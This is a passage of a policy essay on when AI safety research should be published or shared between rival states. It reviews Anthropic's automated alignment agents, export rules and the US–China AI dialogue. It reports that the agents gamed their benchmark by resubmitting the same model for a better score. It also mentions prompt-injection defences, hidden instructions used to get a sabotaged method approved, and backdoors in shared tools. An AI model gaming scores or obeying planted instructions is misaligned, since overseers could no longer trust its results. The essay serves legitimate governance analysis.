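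The researchers also found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. They excluded these attempts.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Outsiders can't easily check this result because they don't have the early version.

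Anthropic released the agent software so that others could "build on it and use it to align their own models". The benchmarks are public too. A reviewer therefore had to assess at least the training methods the agents found and the agent software itself.

### Did the training methods raise capabilities?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a narrower title, reports that scores for following instructions fell after the fixes on all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points in the run on reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. Anthropic's summary, however, says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

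These methods passed because the check was weak. The 95% interval around a score p on n questions extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The instruction test had 200 questions. The researchers would reject a modified model only if its whole interval lay below the original model's. If the original scored 70%, its interval would extend about 6.4 points either way, so a modified model would have to score below about 57% to be rejected.

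The more important problem for the balance test is that the check covered only losses, so a method that made a model much more capable would have passed. There is no sign of this in the reported scores, since instruction following got worse every time. The methods therefore probably meet the minimal-externalities standard, but the tests were too small to rule out a modest gain, and they left out coding and long tasks.

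### Why the agent software could speed up other research

In the basic loop, the agents read papers, propose a change, train a model and try to raise a score. None of these steps is specific to alignment. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks with tests of mathematics or programming and run the same loop. The scoring program already measures knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following for every method, so a user could start by making one of those the target.

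Several of the study's findings would also help someone building agents for capabilities research. In an experiment on sycophancy, stopping the agents from reading each other's results cut the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison uses single runs, but sharing results and surveying the literature could help any team of research agents.

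Earlier work also suggests that the approach can work on other tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities, because some alignment failures appear only after days of work, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. A tool that depends on quick feedback may therefore be more useful for capabilities research.

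The release may have done little harm. Half an hour of training on a small model is very different from developing a frontier model, and a method that works at one scale may fail at another. Similar tools were also already public. Wen and colleagues had released their code, and in March Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had released *A3*, an agent that corrects safety failures. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that frontier models already help develop their successors, so large laboratories probably gained little.

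### How the screens treat the agents

The balance test can assess the ten training methods but not the software, because nobody measured how much the software could advance capabilities. One way to measure this would be to have the agents try to improve results on a capability benchmark and compare their progress with that of human researchers. The result might itself be hazardous, since a large gain would show readers that the software can also be used to advance capabilities.

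The questionnaire is clearer. Question 12 lists "researching" and "recursive self-improvement", so an author should tick the box. In *X-Risk Analysis*, Hendrycks and Mazeika also discuss a similar project, AI systems that do research in moral philosophy. They advise researchers to use existing capabilities and avoid advancing general research ability. Chen and colleagues used existing models, but their software may make those models better at research.

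Conjecture would start the project as secret because the software could conceivably advance capabilities. MIRI would probably withhold it too, despite the stated benefit to other developers. Both verdicts depend on forecasting how people will use the software, while the balance test covers only the models that the agents trained. The attacker-defender test favours release for a different reason. Someone could reverse the score and search for ways to remove an open model's safeguards, but skilled attackers can already do this by fine-tuning, without a team of research agents.

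A reviewer could also split the release by publishing the training methods and benchmarks but sharing the software only with developers. This would have made more sense before similar tools were public. The paper also describes the loop in enough detail for a skilled team to rebuild it, so withholding the code would mostly have slowed small developers, including those who wanted to make their models safer.

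The software might also make a model look safer than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by using several benchmarks and hiding one from the agents. When they gave agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively.

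A developer who downloads the software and uses a single benchmark could make the same mistake and release an unsafe model. Under the balance test, the high score would count as a safety gain, and Conjecture's policy wouldn't cover the problem. A careful author might mention it under question 10 of the questionnaire, since false confidence could lead developers to deploy dangerous systems sooner.

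## Criteria proposed for sharing safety research between rival states

A government that gives safety research to a rival knows who will read it, unlike an author who posts a paper publicly. It also has to consider direct contact with the rival's scientists, who may visit its data centres or write code for its systems. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) discuss this situation, with the United States and China as their main example.

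They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. States coordinate when they endorse a shared view or pursue the same goal separately, as 27 countries and the European Union did in a 2024 statement on AI safety. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI research more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety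 researchers.

Universities and governments check research collaborations. They may ask researchers to look up a partner on sanctions lists, consider its military links and consult the US list of controlled goods and technologies. Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these checks consider the specifics of the technology involved, and wrote their criteria to fill that gap for AI safety.

### The risks of working with a rival

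The paper's summary lists three risks: advancing dangerous capabilities, sharing sensitive information and giving a partner opportunities for harm. The main text splits the first risk in two, because a state may worry about how far AI advances overall or about who benefits.

A small calculation shows why the division matters. Let ΔL be the amount by which a shared result raises the leading state's capabilities, and ΔR the amount by which it raises the rival's. As long as the leader stays ahead, the global frontier moves by ΔL and the leader's advantage changes by

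ΔL − ΔR

Suppose the leader's capabilities score 100 and the rival's score 90. A new method that adds 4 points to each moves the frontier to 104 and leaves the leader's advantage at 10. Sharing a method the leader already uses might add 5 points to the rival's score and none to the leader's, which would halve the advantage without moving the frontier. The balance test would not measure that loss, because it compares one model before and after a change.

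Safety research can involve sensitive information about subjects other than AI. Researchers estimating how much damage AI-enabled cyberattacks could do to a country's power grid need to know the grid's weak points, which few governments would describe to a rival. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons raise the same problem.

Joint research creates more opportunities for harm than sharing its results does. Unlike someone who only reads the finished paper, a partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides will use, or divert computing power meant for safety experiments to training a dangerous model.

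### How four research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas in which people have proposed or begun international cooperation. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Area | Capabilities | Sensitive information | Opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Mostly low, unless checking a system reveals properties its developer did not know about | Possible, especially with hardware or inspections | Hidden backdoors that let a state fake compliance |
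| Protocols and best practices | Minimal where both sides already know the material | Avoidable by choosing less sensitive topics | No direct access to systems, but states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure | General tools may also speed up capabilities research | Possible when it builds on national systems | Misused computing power, tampering |
| Evaluations | Low overall, but methods for drawing out a model's best performance can help a rival | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared benchmarks, higher for joint testing |

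They judge the first two areas less challenging than the others, though they don't advise states to avoid infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for checking claims about an AI system or the resources behind it. They carry less risk because they mainly confirm or refute something a state has already said. For example, checking a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset would reveal much less than finding out from scratch what the training data contained. Verifiers could also check claims about how much computing power a training run used or whether a model generated a particular video.

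States can also limit what a verifier sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI agreement could restrict checks to claims both sides had specified in advance. Limiting what inspectors see is harder inside a data centre, where an inspector counting chips might also learn what security equipment protects them. Some proposed devices would avoid part of the problem by working independently of the AI chips' design.

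A state is more likely to trust a measuring device that it helped to build, which gives joint development an advantage here that it lacks in most research. But a partner could also build a way to cheat into the device, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the mechanism openly and paying outsiders who find flaws. The main difficulty for now is technical, because methods for proving that software meets a specification cannot yet handle language models or complex autonomous agents.

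Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They are suitable for rivals to share because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. Two states can agree on which incidents to report without either explaining how it trains models. They can also survey published research together, as 30 countries, including the United States and China, did for an interim scientific report on AI safety in 2024.

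Infrastructure is less suitable for sharing because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a more capable model, and a software package that makes safety research easier may do the same for other research. Some tools carry little risk, though. Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*, software platforms for testing models, can probably be used without revealing details of national systems, and an international network of safety institutes used both in a trial exercise.

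Evaluations are difficult to share because a good test of a dangerous ability has to bring that ability out. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. The instruction helps evaluators find out what a model can do, but also helps anyone who wants better answers. A numerical test of a dangerous ability can also show someone trying to build that ability whether they are making progress. Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as bias, false statements and the reliability of testing methods. Models may also need testing in many languages, which no country's experts can do well alone.

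### Objections to the ranking

Bucknall and colleagues based the ranking on expert judgement, not on measurements of how much past projects leaked or how far they advanced a partner's capabilities. They say their list of risks may be incomplete, and they did not set out to compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. A high rank therefore means that cooperation looks relatively safe, but not necessarily that it is worthwhile.

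Protocols may look safe mainly because states exchange so little when they write them. If both sides contribute only what everyone knows, neither gains a new defence or a better way to detect deception. Agreement can still be useful without new knowledge. Governments that count incidents the same way can compare their records, and if they use the same danger threshold, each can tell when the other has crossed it.

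Protocols are also more political than research. International trade rules push countries to adopt international standards in place of domestic ones, and Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese organisations have used these rules to impose standards favourable to themselves on foreign companies in China. They argue, however, that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

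A more serious problem is that projects within one area differ so much. Inspecting a data centre, which counts as verification, could expose far more than testing a model for bias, which counts as evaluation. The paper's discussions of narrower topics within each area are more useful than its overall ranking. A government could use the ranking to decide where to look first, but it would still have to assess each project.

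Some of the paper's reassurances also seem too broad. It argues that shared infrastructure is unlikely to give a rival a large secret advantage, because each side could see the other's progress on a common system. This makes sense for a shared computing cluster, but a partner can copy a software package and run it on its own computers. The paper also considers tests of monitoring systems less risky than tests of models, but a test that reveals which attacks a monitor misses would help someone plan an attack.

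### Mutual interest in the Singapore Consensus

Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, have proposed a simpler criterion in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), which followed a conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The paper describes "areas of mutual interest", which are research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety.

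The document marks several examples:

- carefully defined risk thresholds;
- warnings that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse;
- records of serious AI incidents, and shared systems for reporting them;
- lessons about which risk-management frameworks work.

It qualifies the second example by saying that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, rather than just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". A state could therefore warn a rival that a model helps with cyberattacks without explaining how its testers got the model to do so.

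*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* changed the criterion. Areas of mutual interest are now those with "minimal downside risks in collaborating on" them, and the summary excludes sensitive intellectual property. The new criterion can rule out sharing that the old one would allow. If sharing a defence brought a state 10 units of benefit and 3 units of risk, it would be in the state's self-interest, but the risk might be too large to call minimal. The new criterion also doesn't require any benefit, so a harmless project that achieves nothing would qualify, as it could under Bucknall and colleagues' ranking.

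The 2026 edition is less cautious about evaluations. Its passage on dangerous capabilities describes better evaluations as an area of shared global interest and calls for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities, but it omits the earlier caveat. The reason for that caveat still applies, because anyone who learns a technique for eliciting a hidden ability can use it. Some of the other priorities would reduce the risk of sharing. One is "double-blind" testing, in which the tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test. Another is hardware that would let a company or a state prove it had kept a commitment without revealing proprietary information.

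Both editions of the Singapore document cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on all three documents. The three documents' agreement on verification and risk-management standards is therefore not independent confirmation. The Singapore editions add the support of a larger group, including Chinese academics and company researchers, although the 2025 contributors signed as individuals and did not commit their governments.

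### Export rules for published and unpublished research

The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to published technology, meaning technology made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. This includes a paper on an open website and a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author or journal reviewer with the intention of publishing it. The regulations also exempt the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. Some encryption software falls under separate rules.

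The export exemption for published research does not cover a method that a laboratory keeps secret. Sharing the method is not necessarily illegal, but the laboratory may need a licence, depending on the technology, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Explaining it to a Chinese citizen working in the United States can count as an export. A laboratory can therefore face fewer legal obstacles to publishing a method than to showing it confidentially to one Chinese institute. Withholding a paper for safety may bring it under export rules that would not have applied if the laboratory had published it.

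China requires a licence to export technologies on a restricted list, which since 2020 has included some AI technology, such as interactive interfaces and personalised recommendation. It is less clear how Chinese rules treat safety research that is already public.

According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, an interim American rule in November 2026 increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. The rule would probably make it harder for the United States and China to share a computing cluster for safety research, though it is not about published papers.

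### The US–China dialogue

Bucknall and colleagues note that the American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments began a new dialogue in September 2026, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led its first session. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these exchanges within wider talks on trade. Later that month, President Trump and President Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

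*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are almost identical. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned sharing research. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council called it AI and said "in November".

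Neither quoted statement defined an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree when to notify each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Experts VOA interviewed for the article expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents but not to cooperate on technology.

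Chinese expectations for November were more detailed. The commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations and listed three possible subjects:

1. common standards for classifying AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
2. rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a state fails to report one;
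3. a broader setting for AI governance, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

The first two are protocols of a kind that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe. States could agree on them without disclosing how to build or attack a model, although a useful incident report might still have to describe a weakness.

Bessent gave more detail on testing, saying on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If this means comparing the stages of a testing programme, it is also a protocol. If American testers explain how they elicit a model's most dangerous abilities, they would be sharing what the 2025 Singapore document warned about. Bessent did not say where the limit on sharing would be.

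In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that later talks cover a related subject, what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could compare these requirements without exchanging the technical methods companies use to meet them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military actions autonomously. This agreement on how to use AI was separate from the next session of the dialogue, which UDN reported both sides had set for 27 November. On 24 November Caixin still described the session as due later that month, and it is unclear whether it took place.

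## Whether a publication screen could decide what rival states share

A state that wants a rival to benefit from its safety research can publish the work or share it privately, and the two choices need different tests.

The existing screens already cover publication. Because a published paper also reaches rival states, a government might want reviewers to count a rival's gain as a further reason not to publish, but it doesn't need a separate criterion.

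States could privately share work that a screen has held back or that nobody has submitted for review. A state might want to share some of it out of self-interest. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval. The state that invented it would be safer if its rival used it too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists sharing safety and security research among the ways states might build trust and race each other less, but leaves open which of these ways would work.

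A screen's decision to withhold a paper doesn't settle whether to show it to a rival, because the answer depends on the reason.

| Why the work is unpublished | What follows for private sharing with a rival state |
|---|---|
| Criminals could misuse it | Sharing may add little risk, since a capable state could probably do the same harm already |
| It would speed up AI development | The rival is one of the few readers with the resources to use it |
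| It exposes weaknesses in national or company systems | The rival is among the worst possible readers |
| It would cost a company sales | There may be no security objection, but the company would have to agree |
| Nobody has reviewed it | Nothing |

An honest, recorded reason for each refusal to publish would help a government decide what to share with a rival state more than the refusal itself would. The government would still need to do its own assessment, because the laboratory wrote its reason with publication in mind, not sharing with one particular state.

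### What a criterion for private sharing would have to do

Both states should be able to apply the criterion and get the same answer. If American reviewers refuse to share a method that Chinese reviewers would have shared under the same rule, Chinese officials can't tell whether the Americans judged honestly or wanted an excuse, and have less reason to share anything themselves. The two sides need to agree only on the facts, such as how much a method would help the recipient. Either side may still decide that a method would help the recipient too much to share it.

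States also have to apply the screen before the recipient sees the content. This is difficult because of what economists call the disclosure paradox, in which a buyer can't value an idea without seeing it but no longer needs to pay once he has seen it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a sale of this kind and finds that an inventor without protection reveals nothing. It gives the example of the clockmaker John Harrison, who showed officials his solution to the problem of finding longitude at sea and, by the paper's account, waited forty years for his reward. Harrison could appeal to the king, but a state that shows its rival a method to find out whether it is safe to share cannot take it back.

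The answer should depend on what the recipient already knows and can do, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's test for attackers. A rival gains little from a method it already has, or one it lacks the chips or engineers to use.

Either state could make false reports. The recipient has a reason to claim it already knows a method, because that makes sharing look harmless. The sender can call a commercial secret hazardous to avoid sharing it, or hand over a tool with a hidden backdoor and describe it as safe. If the criterion relies on unchecked statements, the state that lies will do better.

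The screen also has to cover sensitive information and misuse as well as general capabilities, since a study of a power grid's weak points might not improve anyone's models.

The criterion should allow partial disclosure. If the only answers are yes and no, one dangerous detail is enough to block a whole result. A state might be willing to share a warning, a set of test scores or a defence without describing the attack that prompted it.

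Some of these requirements conflict. The two states can't agree on how much the recipient would gain unless both know what the recipient already has, which it will want to keep secret. Checking whether a report is honest usually requires someone to read the work that the sender doesn't yet want to reveal. No screen is likely to meet every requirement in full, so it is more practical to compare how close each one comes.

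### How the screens compare

The verdicts below are inferences, since their authors designed none of these screens for use between states.

| Screen | Same answer for both sides | Usable before disclosure | Reflects the recipient's position | Resists false reports | Harms covered | Partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance test | Mostly, with agreed benchmarks | Partly, from scores | No | Partly | Capabilities | No |
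| Questionnaire | No | Partly, from the answers | No | No | Mainly capabilities and existential risk | No |
| Attacker-defender test | No | By the sender only | Yes | No | Misuse | Yes |
| MIRI's rule | No | By the sender only | Partly, through choice of recipients | No | Mainly capabilities | Yes |
| Conjecture's tiers | Partly, through an agreed adjudicator | By the sender and chosen outsiders | Partly, through named recipients | Partly | Capabilities | Yes |
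| Laboratory review | No | By the sender only | Partly, when it considers competitors | No | Varies | Yes |

The balance test is the easiest to check, because two states could agree on which benchmarks to use. But the test measures a method's effect on a model, and a government needs to know what a particular state would gain from the method.

Suppose an American laboratory invents a defence against prompt injection, and the defence works fully only with an improvement to training that the laboratory has used for a year without publishing. On its own, the improvement raises accuracy by, say, 4 points.

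| Model used for the measurement | Already has the training improvement? | Change in safety | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's current model | Yes | +10 | 0 |
| An older public model | No | +10 | +4 |

The defence meets even the minimal-externalities standard when measured on the American laboratory's model. But a Chinese laboratory that lacked the training improvement would have to learn it to use the defence, and would gain 4 points of accuracy. If the American laboratory had been 10 points ahead, its lead would shrink to 6, even though it reported every score accurately.

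The test can also be wrong in the other direction. If the Chinese laboratory had already discovered the improvement, it would gain no accuracy from the defence, but a reviewer who saw only the scores for the public model might refuse to share it. Let q be the probability that the recipient already has the improvement. Its expected gain in accuracy is then

(1 − q) × 4

which is 1 point if q is 0.75 and 3 points if q is 0.25. The balance test provides the 4 but not q. The recipient knows whether it has the improvement, but also has a reason to say yes either way. Shevlane and Dafoe's attacker-defender test does consider q, which makes it a useful supplement, though it relies on the sender's guess.

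Experiments on training methods suggest that the 4 may not be fixed either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the compute-equivalent gain of new methods, which is the amount of computing the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the amount the new one needs. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, an older design for language models, was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better level, which takes more computing to reach. A state with large data centres may therefore gain much more from a method than a state with small ones.

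The gain also depends on which other methods the recipient uses. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, efficiency rose by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. A recipient that already has some of the improvements may therefore gain less from the next one than a test on a bare model suggests. The choice of baseline can even determine whether progress appears at all. A series of ever larger transformers with a feature called mixture of experts appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2.

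These experiments tested training efficiency, not safety methods, and the models had at most 29 million parameters, so the estimates for large models are extrapolations. They still show how a test on a small model could mislead a government. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes methods that help about equally at any scale from those that help little, or even do harm, without a lot of computing power. A method from the second group could pass a balance test on a small model, and the rival could then try it on a large one.

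Questionnaires are less useful between states than between colleagues because they depend on the author's candour, and an author whose government wants a particular answer will be less candid. Candour is also risky, because a detailed answer to the X-Risk Sheet's question about possible harms might reveal to the rival the idea the sender wanted to protect.

Under MIRI's rule, a state would keep findings secret by default and choose whom to tell. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing some findings only with other closed research groups, or with groups committed to security and the common good. Most governments already handle secrets this way, so the rule would add little. It also has no test that reviewers could repeat, so if two of them disagreed about a finding, neither could show who was right.

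Conjecture's policy is more useful because it describes a procedure. Two states could copy its coordinators, agreed adjudicator and trusted outsiders if they found people whom both would accept. They could not rely on its enforcement, though, because the threat of a ruined reputation wouldn't deter an intelligence service. Conjecture wrote the policy to prevent accidental leaks and did not intend it to be "spy-resistant".

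A laboratory's screening verdict is hard for a government to use because it may reflect commercial aims. The government would need to see the hazard rating separately from the commercial rating.

### A screen written for sharing between governments

The closest existing model comes from Lara Thurnherr, who also worked on Bucknall and colleagues' paper. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American AI safety institutes to decide what to tell an international network of such institutes. If sharing some information would be beneficial, officials would also ask whether it is proprietary and whether it could advance capabilities or increase national security risks if it leaked.

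| Answers | Decision | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | Share by default | Evaluation standards, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute |
| At least one unclear, neither yes | Decide case by case | Preliminary safety research, detailed evaluation methods, capability forecasts |
| Yes to either | Do not share with the network for now, but perhaps with one trusted ally | Model weights, test results before a model's release, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

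The framework meets several of the requirements. Officials can often answer its questions from a description of the information, before they reveal it. The questions cover all three harms, and a detailed report can fall into a more restricted category than a summary of the same incident. But the framework is for partner institutes, not rivals, and none of its questions cover what the recipient already knows. Preliminary safety research falls in the middle row, so most of the hard cases are left to judgement. Thurnherr recommends splitting the categories more finely and expects the framework to need frequent revision.

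### A combined procedure

Several of these screens could be combined, with each used for the cases it suits best. The following procedure is an inference from their separate strengths, and none of the works discussed here proposes it for research shared between rival states.

1. The two states agree on subjects that they will share without further review, such as incident definitions and standards for risk management. They also agree on subjects that they won't consider, such as model weights.
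2. For other work that changes a model, the sender measures safety and capabilities on public models of several sizes, which both states can download. It tests them with and without any unpublished improvement that the method needs. It gives the other side the scores but not the method.
3. Reviewers acceptable to both states consider what the scores can't show, including misuse, sensitive information and what the recipient probably knows already.
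4. The sender releases approved work in stages, first to named people and later, if nothing goes wrong, to whole institutes or the public.

The American defence against prompt injection would not be on the list of agreed subjects, so the laboratory would test it on public models. The defence would not raise accuracy on models that already have the training improvement, but would raise it by 4 points on the others. The reviewers would then know to look for a version that works without the improvement. Suppose such a version raises safety by 6 points and leaves accuracy unchanged. The laboratory could give this weaker defence to a named Chinese institute and keep the training improvement secret. The institute would get more than half of the safety gain, and the American lead would stay at 10 points.

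Reviewers alone would decide on a theoretical paper or an interpretability finding, with no measurements, so the voting rule matters. Suppose each state appoints three reviewers, and each reviewer independently approves a safe result 80% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time.

| Approval needed | Safe result approved | Dangerous result approved |
|---|---|---|
| All six reviewers | 26% | Less than 0.01% |
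| A majority of each state's reviewers | 80% | 1.1% |
| A majority of the sender's reviewers only | 90% | 10% |

Unanimity would block about three-quarters of the safe results. Requiring a majority on each side looks much better, but it assumes that the recipient's reviewers want to stop dangerous transfers. They may want to allow them, because their country would gain the capability. If they approve everything, the actual protection is the 10% in the bottom row. The recipient's reviewers are more useful for protecting their own side, by looking for backdoors and for methods that don't work as described. Reviewers from a third country would have less reason to favour either side, but experts whom both governments trust might be hard to find.

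### Reviewers would learn the secret

A reviewer who reads a method and votes against sharing it still knows the method, so the refusal protects very little if he works for the recipient's government. A reviewer from a third country would be safer, but he could be bribed, hacked or hired later. The sender could start with a summary and show reviewers more only when they could not decide without it. Each reviewer would then learn fewer secrets, but the hardest cases would still require the most disclosure.

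Another possible answer is to let software inspect the work. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the buyer and seller of an invention each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to keep outsiders from reading or changing what runs inside it. The agents examine the invention and negotiate. The hardware releases the invention and the payment if they agree, and deletes everything if they don't. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), which studies AI agents in this setting, describes the release as a single transaction, so neither side can receive its part while withholding what it owes. For states, the payment could be another piece of research, though this application is an inference.

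Stephenson and colleagues accept that people sometimes break into such hardware. They therefore divide the secret among several providers, so that at least k of them must collude to read it. Let p be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C the penalty if the providers are caught. A secret of value ω is safe in their model if

ω ≤ kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.3, requiring one provider protects a secret worth up to 0.43C, while requiring three protects one worth up to 5.7C. The model assumes that providers are businesses that fear the penalty, C. A government that ordered a breach could shield its own companies from punishment, which would bring C close to zero and leave almost nothing protected. Two rival states would have to choose the providers so that neither government controlled k of them. If a secret is worth more than the limit, the seller in the model can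 choose to reveal just part of it, which would suit a staged release.

The agents also have to judge research well. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable model could act as a trusted third party between people who distrust each other. The model would keep no memory of what it read, and its output would be strictly limited. A research screen might output only "share", "share in part" or "refuse". But both states would have to trust the model, and either might suspect the other of training it to favour one side. A sender could also hide instructions in a submission to get a sabotaged method approved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes secure hardware for judging funding applications, warns that applicants could hide instructions in the same way,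 because they control the text.

Checking scores is easier than judging ideas. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside secure hardware, so that outsiders can confirm the result without seeing the model or the confidential data. They still have to trust the hardware's makers, and a Chinese reviewer may be reluctant to trust an American chip company. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, would remove much of that dependence. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses them to show that a model with secret weights achieved its claimed benchmark score. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extend the idea to questions about training data. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment,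 which fixes the data and weights without revealing them, and later proves that each answer came from that data and those weights.

Neither tool hides the model's general architecture, so neither would help much with a finding like H3, where the architecture is the secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for language models with tens of billions of parameters. The sender could use them on small models, but small models may not show how much the method helps a large one. Even a proof that the scores are genuine would not show a reviewer whether the method was safe to share. These tools could make the measurements in a combined procedure more trustworthy, but people would still have to make most of the judgements.

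### Whether governments and companies would take part

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. No comparable method exists for detecting unpublished ideas.

The literature on verifying AI agreements helps only a little with this question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checks that would protect company and state secrets, but they are meant to show whether a state has obeyed rules on large-scale AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible and that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace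 them. When the secret is a research idea, however, the sender is trying to prevent access. The Joint Verification Experiment is a more encouraging precedent. Bucknall and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification despite their rivalry. But the two states were developing a way to check an agreement, and did not have to show each other their most valuable research.

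Companies might also refuse to share their work. Much of the relevant research belongs to private laboratories, and Thurnherr warns that if a safety institute shares their information too widely, the laboratories may stop providing it. A government could require companies to submit safety research for review, but that would give them a reason to describe it vaguely or avoid labelling it as safety research. It would be simpler for the government to buy the right to share a defence, and doing so would also show whether the company's objection was commercial.

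Submitting work for review also reveals its existence to the rival. From scores on a public model, the rival could infer that a defence against some attack is possible, and from a gap between two sets of scores, that there is an unpublished training improvement. Conjecture treats even its interest in a known technique as hazardous for this reason. A sender could have its own reviewers screen the submission first, or wait and submit several results together, but a rival with good researchers might still work out a lot from the scores.

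There is no good reason to withhold most safety research that is safe to show a rival state, since publication is easier, faster and open to more critics. The exceptions are results that a capable state could use responsibly but criminals could abuse. One example is a weakness that American and Chinese models share in their safeguards. Both governments want their developers to fix it, neither gains much general capability from learning of it, and publishing the details before a fix would help attackers. The sender would still have to consider whether the rival's intelligence services would exploit the weakness before its developers fixed it.

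The two governments could test the procedure without risking a secret by applying it to old papers. Reviewers who didn't know a paper's later history would see what its authors knew at the time and decide whether to share the paper. The organisers could then compare these decisions with what happened next. They would need to use less famous papers, because it would be hard to find experts who had never heard of induction heads or RLHF. If American and Chinese reviewers disagreed on most of the papers, the governments would know that the procedure was not ready for unpublished work.
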